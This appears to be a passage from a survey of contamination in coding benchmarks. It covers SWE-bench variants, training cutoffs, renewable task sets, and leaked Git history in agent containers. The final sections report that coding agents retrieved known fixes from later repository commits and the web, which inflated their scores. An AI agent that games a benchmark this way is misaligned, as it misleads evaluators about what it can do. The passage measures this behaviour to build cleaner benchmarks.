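These figures are for patches, while Long Code Arena uses whole new files. A new file may change a lot in its first months, as its author finds mistakes and adds features. A patch usually corrects code that mostly works, and removing it would bring the bug back, so patches should last longer than lines in new files. But many of the patches also had years to disappear, while Long Code Arena's oldest targets were less than two years old when The Stack v2 reached its cutoff. It's hard to tell which difference matters more. Searching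 The Stack v2 for the lines that Long Code Arena scores could settle the question.

BenchChecker's results for different models give a rough idea of how fast patches disappear. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 129 remained unflagged with GPT-4o's cutoff and 174 with the later cutoff of Claude 4. Any patch that predates the earlier cutoff also predates the later one, so between the two dates the projects must have removed or rewritten about 45 more patches, or changed them so much that BenchChecker no longer recognized them. Bogomolov and colleagues are right that old code gets overwritten, but for patches in popular projects this happens far too slowly to protect a benchmark.

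### Scores without the flagged tasks

If models solve contaminated tasks from memory, their scores should fall when those tasks are left out. Wu and colleagues checked this using the published results of 159 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. When a developer had not published a training cutoff, the researchers assumed it was three months before the model's release. BenchChecker found that every closed model had trained on all the projects in both benchmarks, as expected for such popular software. For these models, flagging a task therefore depended only on whether the patch was still in the project.

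Every model's score fell, and the relative drop on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, released in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better, but the scores of the other five models from 2025 fell by 8.7% to 14.7%.

Relative falls also exaggerate the trend, because GPT-4 started with such a low score. Its score fell 9.5 percentage points, from 22.4% to 12.9%. Claude 3.7's score fell by almost as much, 9.3 points, but from 63.2%, so its relative fall was only 14.7%.

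Part of each fall occurs because the unflagged tasks are harder on average, not because of memory. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks by how long a programmer would need for them. Tasks of under 15 minutes make up 39% of the full set but 31% to 34% of the unflagged tasks for the models below. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of the full set and about 14% of the unflagged tasks.

One can correct for this by assuming that a model solves the same share of each difficulty group among the unflagged tasks as in the full set. The last column shows how many unflagged tasks it would then solve:

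| Model | Release | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks | Expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 19.9% (26) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (43 of 129) | 44.1% (57) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% (83 of 154) | 60.2% (93) |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 76.3% (133) |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) | 73.4% (128) |
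| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 68.7% (102) |

If BenchChecker had picked the unflagged tasks at random within each difficulty group, the number solved would typically differ from the expected number by about 4. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 solved 9 to 14 fewer than expected, which is more than chance would normally produce. Doubao-Seed, Claude 4 and GPT-5 solved 3 to 6 fewer, which could easily be chance.

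The evidence from the harder tasks is weaker still. Wu and colleagues emphasize that all of the top ten submissions lost at least 20% of their score on tasks of one to four hours, and they infer that models rely more on memory when a bug is difficult. But there are only 42 such tasks. Claude 4's score fell from 14 of 42 to 6 of 25, a relative fall of 28%. Two more solved tasks would have removed nearly all of that fall, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five. The agreement among the ten submissions adds little evidence, because they share the same 42 tasks and six of them use the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

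The unflagged tasks are also not a random sample. Most of the 500 patches date from before 2023, so for recent models a task usually goes unflagged because someone later removed or rewrote the patch. That may happen more often where the code is complicated or the first fix was poor. These tasks could therefore be harder than their time estimates suggest, even for a model that has not memorized them.

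Better generalization is one possible explanation for the shrinking gap, and mislabeled tasks are another. A model from 2025 may have trained on The Stack v2 or other older collections as well as on recent snapshots. It would then have seen many patches that have since disappeared, and BenchChecker would wrongly count those tasks as clean. With memorized tasks in both groups, the gap would shrink even if the model relied on memory as much as before.

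A model can also fail a task whose answer it has seen. In *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek Coder further on a quarter of the tasks from two benchmarks. Afterwards it solved one of two example tasks from the training set but still failed the other. Wu and colleagues identified 30 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all of the top ten submissions failed. In 16 of them, the main problem was finding the faulty code. For one bug in Django, the right fix was a single line in a function that returns a time zone's name, but the model edited a different function. BenchChecker flags tasks whose answers a model had the chance to learn, so the fall in scores is only a rough measure of the effect of that chance.

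### Repositories created after the cutoff

Code dated after the training cutoff should avoid these problems, and some researchers treat such a date as proof that the model never trained on the code. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) tests whether DeepSeek-V3 can separate unrelated changes that a programmer mixed in one commit. To rule out memorization, the researchers collected 300 such commits made after the model's release on 26 December 2024. The model's accuracy on them was 57% in C# and 55% in Java, compared with 60% and 59% on the older data. The researchers attribute the small differences to a lack of memorization. This is reasonable, although the new commits could have been slightly easier, which would hide some of the effect of memorization.

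Using the release date avoids doubt about the cutoff, since nobody can train a model on a commit that doesn't exist yet. But the code in a commit may be older than the commit itself. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark built from open-source circuit designs, warns that an earlier version of a design may predate the commit the benchmark uses. Long Code Arena dates the Fuzz Introspector file to 2022 or later, but the file has a 2021 copyright notice, so it is probably a software example of the same problem.

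RepoBench shows how common the problem may be. Its newer version, *RepoBench v1.1 (Python)*, covers repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023, and its builders also compared the files with The Stack v2 to remove duplicates. Wu and colleagues ran the first half of BenchChecker, the test for whole projects, on 580 repositories from version 1.1:

| Model | Repositories flagged ($p < 0.05$) | Share of 580 | Repositories without a single hit ($p = 1$) |
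|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13.4% | 292 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 82 | 14.1% | 278 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11.7% | 290 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the flags to code reuse, because a new repository can contain old code. One repository flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content has been on GitHub since 2018.

GPT-4o could have trained on a few of the new repositories themselves. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) puts its training cutoff at about October 2023, the month the first of these repositories appeared. But GPT-4o had the fewest flags. Code Llama had 78, and an overlap in dates can't explain any of them, because the model came out in August 2023, before any of the repositories existed.

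False alarms could explain more. With a threshold of 0.05, the test should flag at most 5% of repositories that a model has never seen, or 29 of the 580. The actual counts are more than twice that. However, the 5% limit holds only if $P_0$ is right and the queries are independent. If $P_0$ is too low for repetitive code, a model's good predictions will look like memorization.

Wu and colleagues measured false alarms on 100 repositories per language, all created after September 2023. The rates ranged from 0% to about 30%, depending on the model and the benchmark. StarCoder2's rate in Python was 1% in the comparison for SWE-bench Verified and 29% in the one for BugSwarm, although both used the same 100 new repositories. The threshold was probably different in each comparison, so we can't tell from these rates how many of the 68 to 82 flags are wrong.

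Wu and colleagues trace 90.3% of the false alarms to reused code. One of the repositories, for example, was built on a common template for Spring, a Java framework, and the model completed rare names that came from the template. The model had never trained on the repository, but it had trained on the template's code, so the warning is still correct for someone choosing completion tasks.

Exact-match scores were also higher in the flagged repositories than in the others, by up to 60% in relative terms. Memorization would produce this difference, but so would predictable code, because a model can guess more lines of standard code correctly in both the test and the benchmark. To separate these explanations, researchers could search older datasets for each flagged repository's target lines and compare the scores for lines with and without an earlier copy.

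Copies are common enough to matter. The *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that the first version began with 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique, so each distinct file appeared about ten times on average. The card also warns that near-duplicates can end up in test sets.

Benchmark builders can look for such copies before they publish. World of Code, the archive that Jahanshahi and Mockus used, holds more than 26 billion file versions and lists the projects containing each one in order of commit time. A builder can look up a target file there to see whether it existed before its supposed date. This finds only exact copies, since changing one character produces a new version. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* could help find edited copies. It covers 224 million GitHub repositories as they stood in August 2025 and groups files that share most of their short word sequences. A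 target from 2026 that closely matches one of these files is older than its date suggests. Neither resource would reliably find a single function copied into an otherwise new file.

### When does the training data end?

Comparing dates also requires the right cutoff, and published cutoff dates vary in meaning. Liu and colleagues used 9 February 2023 as The Stack's cutoff for the original RepoBench. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, the dataset's project page, that was the deadline for programmers to have their code removed from version 1.2. BigCode had downloaded the files between November 2021 and June 2022. The mistake did no harm, because it left a gap of about eight months between the last training file and the first test repository. A cutoff set too early would have put training data into the test set.

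Commercial models are harder to check. Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* that several developers publish no cutoff, and that post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior, can use newer data than the main training run. If the published cutoff covers only the main run, code from the following months may still be in the training data.

When a model's training cutoff is unpublished, researchers have to estimate it. Wu and colleagues did so by subtracting three months from the release date. A wrong estimate changes BenchChecker's result only for patches that entered or left the project between the estimated and actual cutoffs. If a benchmark relies on dates alone, a cutoff set two months too early means it includes two months of code that the model may have seen.

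Scores can be used to check a model's stated cutoff. If the model has memorized old problems, it should do better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* applies this idea to programming contest problems, whose dates are public. Later contests tend to be harder, so it compares each model with others whose cutoffs come after all the problems. Any change in those models' scores from earlier to later contests must come from the problems themselves.

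DeepSeek-V3-0324, with a cutoff of July 2024, scored about 5 points better on earlier problems after this correction, with an uncertainty range from 1 point worse to almost 12 points better. The differences were clearest when the researchers split the problems at April or May 2024 instead of July. They don't claim to have detected leakage for this model, but they consider the pattern consistent with training data that thins out gradually. This is plausible because people keep copying and discussing a solution for months after it first appears. Code from just before a cutoff may therefore be rare in the training data, and a model may do no better on it than on code from just after.

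Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model is free of contamination. *SGAnalog* compares scores from the two periods for two models and finds no consistent advantage on the older circuits. The paper doesn't treat this as an estimate of contamination, because the circuits differ in difficulty between the periods and similar designs occur in both.

### New commits written by AI models

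Even with a correct cutoff and a search for copies, old code can still enter a benchmark through commits written by language models. Kadam writes that these models now produce a large share of new code, and cites a study that traced faults to AI-written commits in thousands of GitHub repositories. Many of those faults were still in the latest versions of the projects, so the code around them had lasted too.

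Suppose the expenses project's developer asks a model to write `save()` in 2026 and commits the result unchanged. The commit date is later than the model's training cutoff, but if the model reproduced a function from its training data, the benchmark target is a near copy of that function. Other models trained on the same public code may also be able to reproduce it.

The score can be too high even if the model wrote original code. If researchers later test the same model on `save()`, it will tend to choose the same names, argument order and layout as before. This raises its exact-match score, although the model has memorized nothing and may be no better than its competitors at writing correct code. Tests are less sensitive to style, so pass@1 should be less inflated. It could still rise if programmers mostly commit AI-written functions that worked at the first attempt, because the benchmark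 would then contain more tasks that models can easily solve.

It's unclear how much this raises scores in practice. Some coding tools add their names to the commits they help write, so researchers could make a first estimate by comparing a model's scores on commits that name its own tool, commits that name a competitor's, and commits that name none. Higher scores on its own tool's commits would suggest that the model is recognizing its own coding patterns. The commits that name no tool would still include AI-written code that programmers had pasted in without a label, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. Restricting a benchmark to commits from before such tools existed would avoid the problem, but nearly every current model could have trained on that code.

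## How long does a dated benchmark stay clean, and how can it be renewed?

A set of dated tasks stays clean for any model whose training data ended before the tasks appeared, but it goes stale for newer models with later cutoffs. In 2025 this could happen within four months of a task's publication, so some benchmark builders now collect new tasks every month, and others keep their tasks private.

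### One task, two models

Suppose a programmer reports a bug on GitHub in January 2025 and a colleague publishes the fix that month. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) lists a training cutoff of November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and March 2025 for Claude 4. Claude 3.7 can't have trained on the bug report or the fix, so a task made from them is a fair test of that model. Claude 4, released in May 2025, may have trained on both.

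Nobody can therefore call a benchmark clean without naming the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes this a rule for each pair of task $x$ and model $M$:

$$\text{eligible}(x, M) \iff p(x) > T_M$$

Here $p(x)$ is the date the task's material first became public, and $T_M$ is the training cutoff, as before. When someone added the task to a benchmark doesn't matter. If builders collect two issues (bug reports or requests) in September, one posted publicly in May and the other in August, only the August issue is eligible for a model with a June cutoff.

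The rule replaces the commit date with the date of first publication because a task has several parts, and some may be public before the commit. For example, an issue opened in February may be fixed in April. The training data of a model with a March cutoff would include the issue but probably not the solution, unless someone had already worked it out in the issue's discussion. Excluding the task is the cautious choice.

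Jarmak adds two limits. First, a model's developer may have had private access to material before it became public. For example, a company could share its private code with an AI developer under a contract and publish it a year later, which would make $p(x)$ a year too late. Second, every published set of tasks ages, because later models can train on it.

Benchmark builders sometimes speed up this ageing. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 21,000 tasks with working test environments, partly so that others can train models on them. The release includes the 294 tasks in its benchmark.

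### Why the repository's age is a poor substitute

Looking up when a repository was created is easier than dating every task. Jarmak's evaluation framework splits results by repository creation date and warns if the two groups' scores differ by more than five percentage points. Jarmak acknowledges that this date is coarser than the rule requires, since a repository can be years older than the issue that becomes a task.

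The plotting library matplotlib, for instance, predates large language models but supplied 85 of the tasks in SWE-bench-Live, which accepts only issues from 2024 onwards. A split by repository age would put all 85 in the "old" group, even for a model whose training data ended in 2023. These clean tasks would bring the old group's average score closer to the new group's, which can hide contamination. The new group would also contain only young projects, which tend to be smaller, so the two groups would differ in difficulty as well as exposure.

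### Benchmarks that keep collecting

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live both use the SWE-bench format, in which a model receives an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes the project's tests. Setting up a working environment for each old snapshot had been the slowest step, so both replaced most of the manual work with language models.

Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. They kept those that resolved a single issue, changed between one and 15 files and included tests, which left about 153,400. They then used a language model to write installation instructions from each project's documentation. Finally, they filtered the candidates by running the tests before and after each fix, as HumanEvo's builders did, and kept 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories.

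SWE-rebench compares each task's date with the model's release date instead of its training cutoff, and marks any result that includes tasks older than the release as potentially contaminated. This avoids uncertainty about the training cutoff, but it also flags many results that are probably clean. The project's leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) tested a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026 on 57 tasks from February. All 57 are older than the release, so the rule flags the result even if the model's training data ended months earlier. This will usually happen with the newest models, because people want their scores before a month of newer tasks exists.

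By June 2026, the set behind the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* had grown to 860 Python tasks, grouped by month (Andriushchenko, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the February tasks, at 65.3%. The best score in the 2025 paper was 31.1%, but the tasks and test method have changed since then.

SWE-bench-Live began with a wider window. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all based on issues from January 2024 to 20 April 2025. They also applied a temporal split to the packages each project depends on. Old projects often request the latest version of a package, which may no longer work with them, so they limited the installer to versions released by the snapshot date.

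In June 2025, the project's website, SWE-bench-Live (2025), listed 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories. According to the project's code page, Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, the maintainers have planned since September 2025 to add 50 tasks a month to the main set. They keep two smaller sets frozen so that scores remain comparable. One, the "lite" set, contains 300 issues from October 2024 to March 2025.

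No task in the lite set is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, which runs through July 2025, and Microsoft's page warns that the model may have seen the answers. Researchers can still use the frozen set to compare models, but some of those models may have seen the answers while others haven't.

### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was never renewed. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and selected 500. It became a standard measure for new models. On 23 February 2026, 18 months after publishing the set, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

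OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that the tests reject correct solutions. Engineers checked 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4%. The second is training contamination. BenchChecker's results also suggest contamination, since it flagged most of the 500 tasks for every recent closed model that Wu and colleagues tested.

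OpenAI tested three models for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about each task. GPT-5 was given the answer and had 15 turns to get a model to produce it, while another model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't reveal too much. Given a short piece of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix in Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the problem and the fix for another Django task.

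These examples prove that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks it found such strong evidence for, or how much memorization raised the scores. Its most useful evidence on scores comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

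Contamination therefore helps a model more when the test is flawed. A model that has memorized the parameter's name can pass a test that a capable programmer who has never seen the fix will fail. Once the best models solve nearly all the fair tasks, much of any further gain may come from tasks like this one. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

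OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to the news site The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it retracted that advice because of the quality of the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken, mostly because of overly strict or lenient tests or incomplete instructions. Contamination and poor task quality had also ended the use of SWE-bench Verified, and newer tasks would have solved only the contamination.

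### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Dated tasks also allow a simple check for contamination. If a model has memorized public solutions, its score should drop on tasks from after its training cutoff. According to Jarmak, some families of models showed substantial drops of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a programming contest benchmark. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) include this comparison by date in *InteractBench*, a benchmark of 322 contest problems, and plan to release a new snapshot twice a year.

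SWE-bench-Live offers a version of this check for repository tasks, although Zhang and colleagues ran it to see whether newer issues were harder. They grouped the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working through the agent program OpenHands, by the quarter in which each issue appeared. The success rate stayed fairly steady from the start of 2024 to the start of 2025, dipping slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and then recovering. About two thirds of the tasks are older than the model's November 2024 cutoff, and the success rate showed no lasting drop after that date.

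This suggests that having public access to an ordinary issue and its fix during training didn't help Claude 3.7 much. But the same system solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting to SWE-bench, and note that the system did better on the 216 new tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories (22.96%) than on the others (18.89%). A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Even 22.96% is far below 43.2%, so familiarity with the repositories can explain only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from memorizing Verified's 500 tasks, which people have copied and discussed far more than ordinary issues, or from human reviewers having picked clear, solvable tasks for Verified.

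Scores did fall on SWE-Bench+, another benchmark built from repository issues. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues built it in 2024 from issues newer than the cutoffs of popular models, after finding that 94% of SWE-bench's issues predated those cutoffs. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 548 tasks from 12 repositories in SWE-Bench+. Prathifkumar and colleagues describe the fall in success rates from SWE-bench as significant and treat it as clear evidence of leakage.

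Aleithan and colleagues also inspected the SWE-bench tasks that one combination of agent and model had solved. Jarmak reports that in 32.67% of these the issue or its comments contained the solution, and that another 31.08% passed only because the tests were weak. Removing these cases cut the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97% without any change in the dates. If fewer of the newer issues contained solutions, or if their tests were better, scores would have fallen even for a model that had memorized nothing.

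### When harder tasks look like memory

Prathifkumar and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily this can happen. They gave Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 an issue and a list of the project's files, without the contents, and asked which files needed to change. They used SWE-bench Verified, two months of SWE-rebench, and BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other popular projects:

| Tasks | Number | Found at least one correct file (Claude 3.5, 3.7) | Found every correct file (Claude 3.5, 3.7) |
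|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 83.6%, 82.4% | 76.0%, 73.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 87.2%, 81.7% | 43.1%, 44.0% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 74.0%, 70.0% | 28.0%, 22.0% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 68.6%, 59.8% | 21.0%, 17.6% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the models did far better on SWE-bench Verified than on the other sets, and conclude that the models have probably seen its tasks. But the models found at least one correct file about as often in the January tasks, which they can't have trained on, as in SWE-bench Verified. When a fix changes only one file, finding one correct file and finding every correct file are the same. The small difference between the two columns for SWE-bench Verified suggests that most of its fixes change a single file, while many fixes in the other sets change several. This difference in the number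 of files could by itself produce much of the gap in the last column.

A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. When the models were given only the issue text, they still named at least one correct file in more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35% to 39% of the January tasks. They must have learned the file names in training or inferred them from the issue. Having memorized the individual tasks would help, but so would general knowledge of 12 famous projects, and the experiment can't separate the two.

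Both months of SWE-rebench tasks are later than the models' November 2024 cutoff, so training contamination can't explain the fall in results between them. For Claude 3.7, the share of tasks with every file found fell from 44% to 22%. If the tasks were equally hard, a drop this large would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the September tasks were probably more difficult.

Now imagine running the same test on Claude 4. Its March 2025 cutoff lies between the two months, so a similar fall would look exactly like the effect of memory. As in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a reference model can correct for this, here one that trained on neither month. If $B$ is a model's score on the tasks from before the cutoff of $M$, $A$ is its score on those from after it, and $R$ is the reference model, the corrected drop is

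$$\Delta = (B_M - A_M) - (B_R - A_R).$$

Suppose Claude 4 scored 60% on the January tasks and 40% on the September ones. The drop is 20 points, but Claude 3.7 dropped by 22, so $\Delta = 20 - 22 = -2$ and there is no sign of contamination.

Changes in difficulty can also hide contamination. If the later tasks are easier, the reference model might rise from 30% to 40% while the tested model scores 50% on both sets. A model without memorized answers should have improved too, so the steady score still gives $\Delta = 0 - (-10) = 10$ points. The steady results on SWE-bench-Live could hide contamination in the same way, since Zhang and colleagues published them by quarter for only one system.

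The correction assumes that a change in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful if one model is much stronger, because a model that already solves nearly every task can gain few points when tasks get easier. The correction also needs enough tasks, since with only 50 in the later month, a $\Delta$ of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

### The cost of renewal

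Scores from different updates of a renewed benchmark are hard to compare, because the tasks change along with the models. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored 37.9% on the tasks from January 2026 and 58.5% on those from February. A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 43.8% and 57.4%, which put it ahead of K2.5 in January but slightly behind in February. The February tasks may have been easier, but the organisers had also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked examples from the prompt, and started to supply the names of functions that some tests call. The effect of each change can't be determined from these scores.

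Small monthly sets make this worse. The top ten entries in February scored between 60.0% and 65.3%, a difference of about three tasks out of 57. The leaderboard reports an uncertainty for each score (only 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6), but this measures variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, not the effect of which tasks appeared that month. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the project has since moved to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. Larger batches give steadier scores, but the longer window they cover is more likely to include a new model's cutoff.

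The same problem affects a result from the original SWE-rebench paper. Badertdinov and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 as the only model whose performance clearly declined between January and March–April 2025, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages imply that the two sets had 117 and 105 tasks. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone would typically move the difference by about 5 points, which is enough to explain the decline.

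Retesting old models on each new set would keep the scores comparable, but it costs money, and developers withdraw old models. Of the 97 entries on the leaderboard, 63 have no score for February 2026. Open models are better suited to retesting, because anyone who keeps a copy can run it on every future set. The same open model could then serve as the reference $R$ in the correction above.

Another solution is to replace only some of the tasks at a time. Each update to *LiveBench*, a general test for language models, replaces a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole test changes about every six months (*LiveBench*, 2024). Consecutive versions share most of their questions, which researchers can use to estimate how much harder the new version is. But the older questions stay in use while newer models may be training on them.

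Tasks can also break over time. Microsoft's page mentions reports of this for some SWE-bench-Live tasks, and recommends running the original fixes three times first to find and exclude the broken ones. Two teams that do this on different machines may end up with slightly different benchmarks.

### Private test sets

A private test set avoids most of this, since the same tasks can remain in use for years. Researchers can also use one to measure how contaminated a public benchmark has become. Jarmak describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers wrote a private version of a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the private version, although many leading models scored about the same on both. A private version of a code benchmark would need old issues from repositories that have never been public, because answers from public repositories might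 already be in the training data.

Jarmak points out that a private set of tasks also loses its protection if its owners share it widely with model developers or use it repeatedly to improve an agent. Testing a commercial model over the internet sends the task descriptions to the model's developer, even if the solutions stay secret. The owners therefore need to record who has seen the tasks and how often the tasks have been used.

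The stronger objection is that outsiders can't check a private set for mistakes. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, but found its faulty tests only after models had repeatedly failed the same tasks, even though three experts had approved each one. It could audit SWE-Bench Pro, which another company built, because 731 of the tasks were public. A private set may well contain as many broken tasks without outsiders knowing. Even so, OpenAI now calls for more privately written benchmarks, and a developer that wants to track its own models from year to year has good reason to keep one.

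Regularly renewed public tasks are the safer choice for comparing models from different companies. Scores on them vary from month to month, but anyone can see which tasks caused a change, check their dates against each model's cutoff, and recalculate the result without any broken tasks.

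## What must be removed when the model works inside the repository?

A completion benchmark such as Long Code Arena gives the model plain files in a prompt, and the model returns text. If those files come from the parent snapshot, the model can't reach any later code. An agent instead works in a copy of the repository inside a container (a packaged software environment with the project's dependencies installed), often with a network connection. Even when the files in that copy match the right snapshot, its version-control history can still contain the commit with the answer.

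This happens because checking out an old version in Git deletes nothing from its database of commits, which sits in a hidden folder beside the project's files. Suppose an agent has to write `save()` in the expenses project. The builder checks out the snapshot of 3 March, so neither `save()` nor `backup.py` is among the files. But if the builder copied the project in May, the database still holds the commits of 10 March and 2 April.

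*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that the containers for SWE-bench Verified held later commits for a time and that agents sometimes consulted them.

Members of the SWE-bench team later explained that they already had code to remove later history and had thought it was sufficient, but it missed some commits. They repaired the containers and said that only recent models had used the missed commits, in a small fraction of runs. They based that estimate on a quick preliminary search, so it is weak evidence about how many published scores were too high.

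The repair also didn't reach every copy of the containers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a post from the code-editor company Cursor, mentions a second round of cleanup in early 2026, but Cursor's copies were older than the first repair. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found another gap in SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The code that built its containers removed later history only from Python repositories. In repositories in other languages, it removed the link to the online copy but left the local history intact.

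### Scores with the later history sealed

Cursor tested several models on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, first in the standard environment and then in a stricter one. For the stricter runs, it replaced each project's history with a single new commit and blocked internet access except to package registries, the servers from which installers download software.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
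|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | fell by under 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Removing later code hardly changed the ranking of the models in HumanEvo, but it reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 was almost 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard environment and more than 4 points behind it in the strict one.

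Cursor also had a language model read all 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 400 tasks. Yet Opus 4.8 solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the strict environment, so it could apparently have solved most of those 400 without looking anything up, either by working out the fix or by remembering it from training. The number of runs with a retrieved fix therefore greatly overstates how much the score depended on retrieval.

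The auditing model traced the fix to the public web in 57% of all runs and to later repository history in 9%. Cursor blocked access to both at once, so its results don't measure the effect of each one separately.

Cursor is a vendor, and Jain uses the results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But one result is unfavourable to the company: its own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

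Two other groups have made similar measurements. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, worked at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and also used SWE-Bench Pro. They kept the internet off throughout and removed only the later history, leaving earlier commits in place. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of future commits much better than Cursor's does. These are some of their results, with the scores that the models' developers published:

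| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Fall in points | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 54.2% |

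The scores with later history have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the four largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the other models' scores changed by about a point or less.

The last column matters because Gupta and colleagues say their agent program matches or beats the developers' own results. They count Qwen3-Coder Next, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among the models that did better with it, but all three score below the developers' figures once the later history is removed. Some of the program's apparent advantage therefore came from access to the answers in that history.

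Their 6.9-point fall for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with Cursor's fall of under 1 point on the same benchmark, especially as Cursor removed more. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different prompts and agent programs. Jain found that models tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by telling some models to consult the project's history before editing. With access to later history, Qwen3.6 27B beat its score without that history by only 1.7 points under its normal prompt, but by 17.1 points with the new instruction. A small gap under one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the environment is free of leaked answers.

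Zheng, Han and colleagues also blocked the web and removed only later history. None of the eight models they tested on SWE-bench Multilingual scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 fell the most, by 8.0 points, followed by Kimi 2.6, which fell by 5.0. Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0 points, but that is only six tasks in a single run and could easily be chance. In Cursor's tests on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 fell by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on its reasoning setting.

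### What a builder has to isolate

Later code can reach an agent in four main ways:

| Source | What it may contain | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Git's database | Later commits, and the branches and tags that point to them | Delete everything after the cutoff, or start a new history from the snapshot |
| Remote copies | The finished project on GitHub or a mirror site | Remove the stored link and block the connection |
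| Installed software | A later release of the project, or files built from one | Install only versions from before the cutoff and delete other copies |
| The web | The fix, discussions of it, or the benchmark's answers | Block everything by default and allow only what the task needs |
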